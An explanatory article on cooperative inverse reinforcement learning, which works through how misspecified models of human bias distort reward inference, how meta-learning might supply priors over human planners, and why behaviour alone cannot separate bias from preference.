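# Meta-learning models of human bias in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

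## Background: inferring what a person wants from what they do

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model in which a robot (software or a machine) helps a person without initially knowing what they want. The robot estimates what the person wants from what they do, then acts on that estimate. To make the estimate, it needs an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. Most work assumes that people choose well apart from random slips, but decades of research in behavioural economics and psychology show that people repeatedly give in to temptation, misjudge odds and plan only a short way ahead, some more than others.

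Meta-learning, a branch of machine learning, trains a system on many related problems so that it can learn a new one from a few examples. This could help robots handle human error in CIRL. A robot could learn from many people what forms their errors tend to take, then learn within a few interactions how a new person makes decisions, while already helping them.

### Rewards, policies and values

Researchers usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a formal model of someone making a series of choices that affect what happens next. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple example in which a person moves around a small grid of pleasant and unpleasant squares. From any square the person can step in one of four directions or stay put, and each step carries some chance of slipping sideways.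 The squares are the states and the steps are the actions. The transition probabilities give the chance of landing on each square after a given step from a given square. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current square and the step. The reward function, which here represents what the person wants, assigns a number to each state and action. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

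A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that the person can expect from there by following it. The quantity that matters most for inference is the Q-value, Q(s,a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible ever after. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

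which adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over the squares s' where the step might lead.

Suppose a walker on the grid comes to a fork. A bakery worth 6 to her is one step to the left, and a café worth 10 is three steps to the right. She never slips, she can't turn back, and γ is 0.9. Going left has a Q-value of 6. Going right has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, because the café's reward arrives two steps later than the bakery's. The optimal policy is therefore to go right.

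### From behaviour back to reward

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. The data for IRL are a log of states, actions and next states, and, as Kang stresses in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (2026), they include no rewards. Economists face the same problem when they observe workers choosing between job offers. Kang proves that, under standard settings, the model these economists use, dynamic discrete choice, is the same probabilistic model as one common form of IRL.

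A log of actions supports no conclusion about rewards until someone says how rewards produce actions. That assumption is the human model. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most IRL algorithms suppose either that the person acts optimally, or that the person is noisily rational, or that the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. Noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, has the formula

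$$P(a\mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a)\big).$$

Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all available actions turns it into a probability. β measures how good an optimiser the person is. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the probability concentrates on the best action. (Notation varies. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that other authors use α or the inverse of β.) At the fork, where the two Q-values differ by 2.1, the walker goes right half the time if β is 0, about 89% of the time if β is 1, and about 99.8% if β is 3. The formula also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, which is a large part of its appeal.

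There are at least two ways to derive the exponential form, and Kang works through both. In the economists' version, each option gets a random boost that the observer can't see, and the person picks whichever option then looks best. If the boosts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities are exponential. In the machine-learning version, the person gets a bonus for randomness, which leads to the same rule. The Q-value in these derivations differs slightly from the optimal one above because it also allows for noise in the person's later choices. Since both versions predict the same choices, an observer couldn't use a log of behaviour to tell which one is right.

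To infer a reward, the robot inverts the formula with Bayes' rule. Suppose it starts out considering it equally likely that the walker values the bakery at 6 and the café at 10, or the other way round. It then sees her go left. If β is 0.1, that step raises the probability that she prefers the bakery to only about 58%. If β is 1, the probability rises to about 90%, and if β is 3, to about 99.8%. So β also sets how strongly each action changes the robot's beliefs. If the walker in fact prefers the café but can't resist a bakery one step away, a robot with a high β wrongly becomes almost certain that she prefers the bakery, and seeing her go there again makes it more certain.

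### The cooperative version

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that IRL alone is the wrong way to build a helpful robot. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and copies her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward while learning what that reward is. A harder problem is that IRL assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A person who wants the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, and the robot might ask what a certain button does or try making the coffee itself.

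Their definition makes room for this by turning the problem into a game between a human H and a robot R. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, transition probabilities that depend on both players' actions, a discount factor, and a reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ). The parameter θ encodes what the person wants. Play goes as follows:

- A starting state and a value of θ come from a probability distribution that both players know. H sees θ and R doesn't.
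- At each step both players see the state and choose actions, and each then sees what the other did.
- Both receive the same reward, which depends on θ, and the world moves to its next state.

When H teaches and R learns, they do so because it raises their shared payoff, not because the rules require it. *AssistanceZero* (2025) calls this set-up an "assistance game", now a common name, and traces it to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and to earlier work on "hidden-goal" MDPs. The hidden-goal work treated the person as part of the environment, so it could not represent the person's reasons for teaching.

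An example from the 2016 paper shows why an expert demonstration can be the wrong one to give. H and R make office supplies. H goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. R then makes either 50 of each or 90 of a single kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so H slightly prefers staples. If she acts as an expert, she makes two staples and earns 1.02. R concludes that she likes staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1.00, and R concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.1 on R's. In the best solution, H makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

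Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then tested the idea on a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. A demonstrator who acted as an expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little besides where that spot was. A demonstrator who chose her route to help the robot learn also visited the other good areas, and the robot then did better by every measure they used. Both demonstrators were algorithms, so the experiment shows what a good teacher could gain but not whether people teach that way. The team also varied how rational the robot assumed its teacher was, and an intermediate setting worked best. A robot that assumes random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that assumes perfection can't distinguish between the many reward functions that share the same best route.

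The robot can seek information itself. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, observe that people teaching a robot attend to some aspects of a task and neglect others. Their robot identifies the neglected aspects from the teaching data and asks the person to compare options that differ in those aspects. In simulation, this method outperformed a standard way of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

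The human model matters more in an assistance game. The robot keeps a probability distribution over θ and, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes, updates it after each action the person takes. To do this, it needs the person's policy, which gives the probability of that action under each candidate θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues computed the best pair of policies as if the two players could agree on them beforehand, which they acknowledge is infeasible with real people. In practice, a robot has to guess how the person it is helping would behave for any given set of wants.

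### The planner, and why people do odd things

The robot has to guess the person's planner, which Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, define as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and bias. Shah and colleagues add the environment as a second input, so the person's policy is π = D(w, r), where D is the planner, w is the world and r is the reward function. Perfect optimisation is one planner, and the noisy-rational formula gives a family of planners, one for each value of β.

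If we model a person as a reward function and a planner, we can represent their biases in the planner. But two people with different reward functions and different planners can behave identically, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that we can't distinguish them from behaviour alone.

Odd behaviour can come from noise, bias, false beliefs or unusual preferences. Someone who reaches for the salt and picks up the pepper has made a noisy choice. She'll get it right most other times, so her errors average out over many meals. Bias produces errors that tend to recur in the same direction. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The same student will probably do the same with the next paper. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person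 with a false belief, who walks to a noodle shop without knowing it is closed. She plans well and does like noodles, but she is missing a fact. A person who takes the long way home every day may simply enjoy the walk, in which case she is making no error and her enjoyment belongs in the reward function.

The distinctions matter because they call for different help. The noodle lover needs to hear that the shop is closed, the student needs an earlier start, and the walker needs nothing. The categories can overlap. Overconfidence, for instance, means believing wrong probabilities, so it could count as a false belief. In practice, an error counts as a false belief if it goes away once the person learns the relevant fact, and it belongs in the planner if it turns up again in the next situation.

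### Three biases

Hyperbolic discounting is the best known of the biases that researchers write into planners. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes, some of them take the $100. Ordinary discounting by a constant factor γ per day can't produce this reversal. Hyperbolic discounting can, because it counts a reward delayed by d days at 1/(1 + kd) of its full amount, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $100 in 30 days counts as about 3.2 and $110 in 31 days as about 3.4, so the person prefers to wait. On the thirtieth day, the $100 counts as 100 and the $110 as only 55, so the person takes the $100.

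A person with this bias may or may not anticipate it. Evans and colleagues illustrate the two cases with Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian café to a doughnut shop. Alice is naive, meaning that she plans as if her later self will have the same preferences she has now. She takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and when she gets close to the shop she goes in. Beth is sophisticated, meaning that she predicts her own future choices correctly, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Without a longer route, she would either go straight to a nearer doughnut shop or, if she valued the café highly enough, walk past the doughnuts knowing that she could resist them. A robot that assumes these routes are optimal will misjudge both women, because someone with steady preferences would take neither route, whether she wanted the café or doughnuts.

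Shah and colleagues simulate overconfidence as treating the most likely outcome of an action as more likely than it is. On their grid, the overconfident walker takes the shortest path along the edge of a bad region and underrates the chance of slipping into it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) model a closely related bias, the illusion of control, by raising each transition probability to a power n and rescaling the results to sum to one. If a step goes straight 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time, a person with n = 2 plans as if it went straight 97% of the time. At n = 1 the person has the odds right, and for n below 1 they see the world as more random than it is.

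People also plan over short horizons, perhaps because looking further ahead takes too much effort. Chan and colleagues model this by either lowering γ or stopping the calculation after h steps. At the fork, a walker who looks only two steps ahead doesn't consider the café three steps away, so she goes left, even if the café is worth 1,000. This bias misleads a robot more than noise does. A noisily rational walker with β = 1 who prefers the café would turn left about one time in nine, so a robot that watched her for a week or two could still work out what she likes. The short-sighted walker turns left every time, so watching her for longer doesn't help unless the robot allows for her short sight.

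In each of these cases the planner still computes something like the Bellman equation, but changes the discounting, the transition probabilities, or the number of steps. These biases are therefore easy to simulate, and reasonably easy to fit if the robot knows the right family of biases. Real people have several biases at once, some of which nobody has described yet.

### Learning to learn

An ordinary machine-learning system trains on one task with plenty of data. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a network that learns to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. That network can't tell cats from horses, and training a new one from scratch on only ten photographs of each animal will fail. But both tasks involve finding the animal in the picture and attending to its shape. Meta-learning trains on many such tasks to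 learn what they share.

It does this with two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop adapts the system to a single task from a few examples. The outer loop looks at how well the adapted versions did across many tasks and improves the place from which adaptation starts. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, gave what has become the standard example of the approach, known as MAML. Let φ be the starting parameters of a neural network and L_i its error on task i. The inner loop takes a small step that reduces the error on that task,

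$$\phi_i' = \phi - \alpha \nabla_{\phi} L_i(\phi),$$

and the outer loop then adjusts the starting point,

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi - \eta \nabla_{\phi} \sum_i L_i(\phi_i'),$$

where α and η are step sizes and the outer loop measures the error on fresh examples from the same tasks. What the outer loop scores is the performance of φ_i', the parameters after adaptation. The starting point φ may be mediocre at every single task, so long as a step or two from it leads somewhere good. After training, the system meets tasks that it has never seen, adapts to each from a handful of examples, and that performance is the test.

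Hoppmann and Scholz call the starting point a prior for fast learning. The word is apt, but looser here than in statistics, where a prior is a probability distribution held before seeing the data. A MAML starting point is a single set of parameters, which doesn't by itself specify how uncertain the system should be about a new case. That uncertainty matters when a robot is deciding whether to act or ask first.

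Each task in the two loops could be about a person instead of animals, with the person's first few actions as the examples. The inner loop would fit a planner to that person, and the outer loop, running over many people, would learn where the inner loop should start. Shah and colleagues suggested this in 2019 in a line about future work. The analogy is weakest at the error signal, because a photograph of a cat comes with the label "cat", but a person's actions come with no record of what the person wanted. The inner loop's predictions can be tested against the person's next action, but its estimate of the reward function can't be tested directly. The question is whether a robot can adapt its model of how a person decides quickly enough to be useful, without mistaking a bias for a preference.

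## What a wrong model of the person costs

A human model is misspecified when the person's true planner isn't among those the robot considers. The robot still has to explain what the person does, and it can do so only by adjusting its estimate of the reward function. It therefore interprets a mistake that its human model can't produce as something the person wants.

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts each paper a month early and still misses the deadline. Suppose her papers take six weeks, and the robot knows this. If it assumes she is noisily rational, it assumes she knows this too, so it treats her starting four weeks before the deadline as a choice to be late and concludes that she doesn't mind being late. A robot that allowed for her optimism would conclude that she does mind, because she left herself four weeks for what she thought was two weeks' work. The first robot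 might tell her to relax and see her friends, while the second would get her to start sooner.

Each paper the student starts late makes the first robot more confident that she doesn't care about deadlines. Suppose β is 1, and starting in time is worth 1 more than starting late to a student who cares about deadlines and 1 less to a student who doesn't. The robot then expects a student who cares to start late 27% of the time, and one who doesn't to start late 73% of the time. Each late start therefore multiplies the odds that she doesn't care by about 2.7. After five late starts, a robot that began at even odds is 99.3% sure that she doesn't care.

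### Simulated people with known biases

It is hard to measure this damage with real people. Experimenters can't assign someone a bias, and they have no independent record of what the person wanted. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated biased people by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Besides noise, the illusion of control, short horizons and hyperbolic discounting, they modelled three further biases:

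- An optimist multiplies the probability of each outcome by exp(ω × the outcome's value) and rescales the results to sum to one. A negative ω gives a pessimist.
- A person with "prospect bias" feels a gain of r as log(1 + r), and a loss of the same size as c times that amount. Large sums count for less than they should, and if c is above 1, losses hurt more than equal gains please.
- A person with "extremal" bias cares about the best single moment of an experience more than about the total.

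The main test used 20 small random worlds with ten states and two actions each. One of 64 reward functions was the true one. The robot watched the simulated person for 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so approximation couldn't add errors. Chan and colleagues scored the robot by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it finally gave to the true reward function. A robot that ignores the person and spreads its belief evenly over the 64 candidates scores ln 64, or about 4.2. A robot that is nearly certain of a wrong answer and gives the true one a probability of one in a million scores about 13.8.

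When the robot assumed noisy rationality with β = 10 and the person had a different bias, its log loss could exceed that of the prior, meaning it would have done better not to watch the person at all. The choice of human model also mattered far more than which bias the person had. In one case on a five-by-five grid, the person was short-sighted, like the walker at the fork. She went to a reward near the bottom without considering a more distant one at the top, and the robot inferred that the bottom reward couldn't be much smaller than the top one.

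Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily and doesn't measure how badly the robot would behave as a result. A lower β would also have limited the harm, but it would have slowed learning.

In many cases, a robot that knew the type of bias but assumed the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Chan and colleagues also had the robot assume steep discounting when the person actually stopped planning after a fixed number of steps, and the reverse. Both mistaken models of short-sightedness still beat noisy rationality. This is encouraging for meta-learning, because a prior that only identified roughly the right family of bias for a new person could already be useful.

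### When a bias reveals more than good judgement

Chan and colleagues found that a robot with the right model of everyone could learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, though they had expected rational people to be the easiest to learn from. This happened over 30 steps at some strength of every bias except prospect bias. The robot learned the most from an optimistic person with ω = 3.16.

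An example on the five-by-five grid shows why. The grid is icy, so a step goes where the person intends 80% of the time and slips to one side or the other 20% of the time. Falling into a hole subtracts 10 from the reward. The person stands beside a hole, with one reward above her and another below, and the robot has to infer whether they are worth 4 and 1 or 1 and 4. If she steps up or down, she may slip sideways into the hole. If she steps directly away from it, she can only slip up or down, so she is safe. A rational person steps away whichever reward is larger, so the robot learns nothing about which one she prefers.

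The optimist greatly underestimates her chance of falling into the hole. Suppose the next square up is worth 3 to her when the larger reward is above. If slips are equally likely on each side, the real chance of slipping into the hole is 10%. She multiplies that 10% by exp(3.16 × −10), and the 80% chance of going straight by exp(3.16 × 3). After rescaling, she puts the chance of falling in at less than one in a billion billion, so she heads straight for the larger reward, up in one case and down in the other. A robot that knows she is an optimist can tell from that one step which reward is larger.

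The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where a car merges between two slower ones. The robot had to choose among four reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about keeping up speed. Guessing would score 1.386, and lower is better. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the robot scored 1.383, because the driver merged in much the same way whatever the reward. When the driver planned only three steps ahead, it scored 0.690, because drivers who cared enough about speed left the road to overtake instead of merging. The robot knew the planning horizon exactly, which a real robot wouldn't. A second inference method gave similar results, but Chan and colleagues started its search from the true reward weights.

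They also prove that there is no limit to how much more informative an imperfect person's choices can be than a rational person's. Suppose that one action is worth θ, a whole number from 1 upwards, and the other is worth nothing. A rational person always takes the first action, so a robot can't learn θ from her choices. A noisily rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if θ is 2 and 95% if θ is 3, so with enough observations the robot can work out θ exactly. To do this, it must know β. If the robot assumes that β is 1 when it is actually 2, then when θ is 1 it sees her take the first action 88% of the time and concludes that θ is 2.

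### How close the model has to be

No model of a person will be perfect, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that this includes models learned from data. A robot with a meta-learned prior over planners would still be somewhat wrong about each person, so it matters whether a small error in its human model leads to only a small error in the reward it infers.

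In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging one about a robot that picks the reward parameters θ under which the observed actions are most likely. Both results assume that the data would single out the true θ if the human model were right. Hong et al. measure the human model's error by how far its predicted action probabilities are from the person's real ones, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

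The discouraging result applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any human model, any set of observed actions and any error, however small, there is a possible person who differs from the model by less than that error in every state and for every reward function, but whose θ is at least half the width of the possible range away from the robot's estimate. The observed actions are also the most likely ones for that person. (The theorem puts the squared error above half its maximum, which can't hold if the estimate is in the middle of the range. The construction supports a quarter of the maximum.) In the proof, the person is strongly drawn to exactly the actions in the data, over intervals so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. In one example, someone who wants low numbers between 0 and 1 is also strongly drawn to numbers extremely close to 1.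 A robot that sees her choose 1 concludes that she wants high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider such people contrived.

The encouraging result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere by at least some amount c, for both the real person and the model. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

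where the tilde marks the robot's estimate and its human model, the star marks the truth, and the average on the right covers the states that the person visits. Halving the model's error halves the bound. Roughly, the condition means that an action that loses its appeal as θ rises can't regain it later. This is often true, but not always. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid where going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

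The bound can be loose even when the condition holds. If a noisily rational person with β = 1 chooses between nothing and an option worth up to 5, c is about 0.0066 and 2/c is about 300. Guaranteeing a squared error below 1 then requires predictions about as accurate as predicting 50% when the actual probability is 54%. The bounds for particular biases also grow quickly as people look further ahead. With five actions and rewards of at most 1, if a person discounts at 0.98 and the robot assumes 0.97, the bound on the KL divergence is about 167, which is too large to be useful.

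Their experiments turned out better than these bounds would suggest. On small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as they strengthened a simulated bias. They then collected games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As Hong and colleagues moved the robot's model of the player from near-optimal play towards a policy trained to imitate these people, the robot's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved. But the robot had only one number to infer, and the model moved directly towards the right answer, whereas some changes in a real modelling effort could make the model worse.

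They got similar results with simulated players who were still learning the game, though each player stayed at one level of skill. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that researchers have usually assumed a person's policy stays fixed, even when their model learns her errors. That assumption fails when the person improves while the robot watches.

### Discounting and dynamics

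Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors each standard human model can tolerate. They assume the robot has unlimited data and infers a reward function that would produce the observed policy if its human model were right. One test is whether this reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. A stricter test is whether it ranks all policies in the same order, which matters if the robot can't use the best policy and has to choose among the rest.

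A robot that assumes perfect optimality fails both tests under any misspecification. A robot that assumes noisy rationality passes the stricter test if its only error is in β, and fails it otherwise. Similarly, a robot that assumes people maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness can still get the ranking right if its only error is in the weight on that bonus. None of these models guarantees even the right optimal policies if the robot has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities.

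*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a slightly wrong discount factor doesn't guarantee a nearly right ranking of policies, as Skalse and Abate had earlier supposed it would. The paper measures the distance between two reward functions from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. If the person's discount factor differs at all from the robot's, and actions make any difference to what happens next, the robot can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The result covers all three standard models of the person's behaviour.

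The café from the fork shows why. Suppose the robot assumes a discount factor of 0.95, and every visit to the café lasts one step. Add a bonus of 950 for entering the café and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it. Discounted by one step, the penalty counts as 950, so the two cancel. The robot's predictions stay the same, and it can't tell whether the person's reward function contains this pair. If her discount factor is really 0.96, the penalty counts as 960, and the pair amounts to a net penalty of 10 per visit, which cancels the café's value. With a larger bonus and penalty, an even smaller error in the discount factor would have the same effect.

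Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem. The walker with an illusion of control thinks a step goes straight 97% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If on one step she gains 1 for going straight and loses 64 for slipping left, the two cancel exactly under the odds she believes, so she behaves like someone who cares about neither outcome. Under the real odds, she loses 5.6 on average. A robot that assumes she knows the real odds will infer the same reward function for her as for the indifferent person, so it must be wrong about one of them.

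Hong and colleagues bound the damage from a wrong discount factor, but their premises differ from those behind these results, so the two need not conflict. If the robot's parameters allow it to add the café's bonus and charge, the two can grow together without changing the probability of any action. The log-probability curve is flat in that direction, so c is zero and the bound doesn't apply. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which real problems seldom have. They also object that Hong and colleagues compare reward parameters directly, because two sets of parameters can be close together and still rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues list both as limitations.

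A robot's protection therefore depends on which reward functions it considers. A neural network that can assign any reward to any transition could produce huge bonuses that cancel, which is impossible for a robot that only has to locate a landing pad. Skalse and Abate note that their result on discounting no longer holds if only one transition carries a reward, and they expect other restrictions to help as long as the true reward function still satisfies them. They leave open whether a similar result holds for people who discount hyperbolically.

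Skalse and Abate also prove that, for any human model in which policies change smoothly with rewards, two reward functions can be almost as far apart as possible and still produce almost identical behaviour. This can happen when people barely care which option they get. Someone with a very faint preference for tea and someone with a very faint preference for coffee both choose almost at random, so a tiny error in the human model can make the robot confuse them. The distance measure ignores the strength of preferences, so it treats this as a total failure, even though neither person loses much. The results on discounting and dynamics are more worrying because the rewards at stake can be large.

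### Whether noisy rationality is good enough

Rohin Shah, who had led the 2019 attempt to learn human biases, defended the noisy-rational model in a 2020 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. He said a human model needs to give every action a decent probability and better actions a higher one. Noisy rationality does both without requiring a list of human biases. But Shah expected it to need more data than a model with the right biases, and said it would probably reach the wrong answer if people made systematic mistakes.

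A 2022 theorem by Skalse and Abate shows how far this defence goes. Suppose that in every state the person takes each action at least occasionally and takes the best ones most often, though her errors can otherwise follow any pattern. With unlimited data, a robot that assumes noisy rationality will then infer a reward function with exactly the right optimal policies. If she doesn't behave this way, the robot has no such guarantee.

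Random errors usually meet the condition. Suppose the walker at the fork prefers the café but is distracted and turns the wrong way 30% of the time, however much is at stake. This doesn't fit the noisy-rational formula, which makes mistakes rarer when more is at stake. But she still goes to the café on most days, and the robot still learns that she prefers it. If she follows the formula with a different β from the one the robot assumes, the error matters even less in the long run. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, for a closely related model, that the wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. More generally, if a reward function close to the true one explains what the person does in every environment, what the robot learns carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. But β still matters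 for a robot that has to help after seeing five actions.

Whether the robot learns the right preference from repeated errors depends on how often the person makes them. If temptation sends the walker to the bakery on 45% of days, the robot correctly infers that she prefers the café. At 55%, it infers that she prefers the bakery, and it may then take her to bakeries in other parts of town where she would have resisted. The student's error rate is higher still, since she starts every paper too late. Shah described the problem as a coin that comes up tails whenever the person is in the same situation. Under a noisy-rational model, either the repeated tails are a coincidence or she wanted tails, and each paper she starts late makes coincidence less plausible.

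## Why behaviour alone cannot separate bias from preference

The robot that misreads the student's late papers has the wrong model of her. It cannot reliably correct that model by learning her planner and reward function together from her behaviour alone, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour equally well. IRL has other ambiguities even when the robot knows the planner, but these are either harmless or can be resolved with the right data.

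### Ambiguities that more environments remove

Some of the ambiguity is only in the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to each, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so behaviour can't reveal the difference. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this ambiguity is harmless, because the order of the person's preferences stays the same.

Other ambiguities arise because the robot has seen the walker in too few situations. When she goes right at the fork, the robot learns only that the café is worth at least 1.23 times as much to her as the bakery. Suppose someone moves the café further away, and she still goes right when its reward arrives four steps after the bakery's, but goes left when it arrives five steps after. With γ at 0.9, the café must be worth between 1.52 and 1.69 times as much to her as the bakery.

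A less obvious ambiguity is shaping. Let Φ be a function that gives each state any number at all. The reward function

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \Phi(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\,\Phi(s')$$

leads to exactly the same behaviour as r. The bonus of 950 for entering the café and the penalty of 1,000 for leaving it were an example, with Φ equal to −1,000 at the café and 0 everywhere else. According to Kang, this is the only ambiguity left for a noisily rational person who allows for the noise in her own later choices, if the robot knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Two reward functions then produce the same policy if and only if they differ by shaping.

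A new environment can reveal shaping. Suppose the café door starts to stick, and the walker gets in on only half her attempts. A reward function with the bonus and penalty still gives 950 for each attempt, but the discounted penalty now averages 475. Someone with that reward function would push at the door just to get the bonus. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) cites a proof that two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities are enough to identify the reward function up to a constant.

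But these results assume that the robot already knows how the person plans. If the walker looks only a few steps ahead, her response to moving the café will reflect how far ahead she plans, and the robot will mistake this for evidence of how much she likes coffee.

### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, including what she would do in situations that never occur, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her. It has to find a planner p and a reward function R that together produce her policy, so that p(R) = π.

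Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. The student's behaviour is therefore compatible with her caring about deadlines, hating them, or caring only about the colour of her pen.

The same point holds for a robot that uses probabilities. To judge how well a reward function explains the behaviour, it has to average over planners,

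$$P(\pi\mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p),$$

and it can't do this without P(p), the prior over planners. Meta-learning is supposed to provide this prior, but the proof extends to many users, so watching more people doesn't provide it without some further assumption.

A robot that can't tell what the person wants might at least try to limit the damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show how little it can achieve. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

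$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

Suppose the robot has to choose between two actions, each worth anything from −1 to 1 to the person. If it commits to one, it could lose 2 relative to the other. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is at most 1, and it can't guarantee anything better. Watching the person first doesn't improve this guarantee, because every reward function fits her behaviour.

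### Three explanations of one student

Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three "degenerate" pairs, which fit any policy but explain nothing. We can illustrate them by reducing the student's situation to two states, six weeks and four weeks before a deadline. In each state she can rest or work. She rests at six weeks and works at four.

- The indifferent planner always returns her actual policy. Its reward function is zero everywhere, so she wants nothing.
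- The greedy planner takes whichever action has the higher immediate reward. Its reward function gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to whatever she doesn't do.
- The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action has the lower immediate reward. Its reward function gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to whatever she doesn't do.

| Planner | Rest at six weeks | Work at six weeks | Rest at four weeks | Work at four weeks |
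|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

All three predict her behaviour perfectly, but they call for very different help. A robot that believes she wants nothing has no reason to do anything. A robot that accepts the greedy pair considers her flawless and protects her habit of starting late. A robot that accepts the anti-greedy pair gets her to start at six weeks, which happens to be right, but then stops her from working at four weeks.

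The sensible explanation, that she wants to be on time but underestimates the work, also fits her behaviour. So does the explanation that she wants to be late, but her planner reverses that preference and then underestimates the work in the same way.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A simplicity prior gives a higher probability to theories with shorter programs.

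Their argument has two steps. Given any planner and reward function that fit, a program can produce the person's policy by running one on the other, which takes little extra code. And given the policy, a program can produce any of the degenerate pairs, again with little extra code. For the greedy pair, the reward function just looks up what the person does and returns 1 if the action matches. Writing K for complexity,

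$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + \text{a little} \;\le\; K(\text{any pair that fits}) + \text{a little more}.$$

The degenerate pairs are therefore always among the simplest explanations, to within a constant. The mirror image of the true pair flips the sign of the reward and has the planner minimise instead of maximise. It is also about as simple as the true pair, because these changes barely alter the length of the program.

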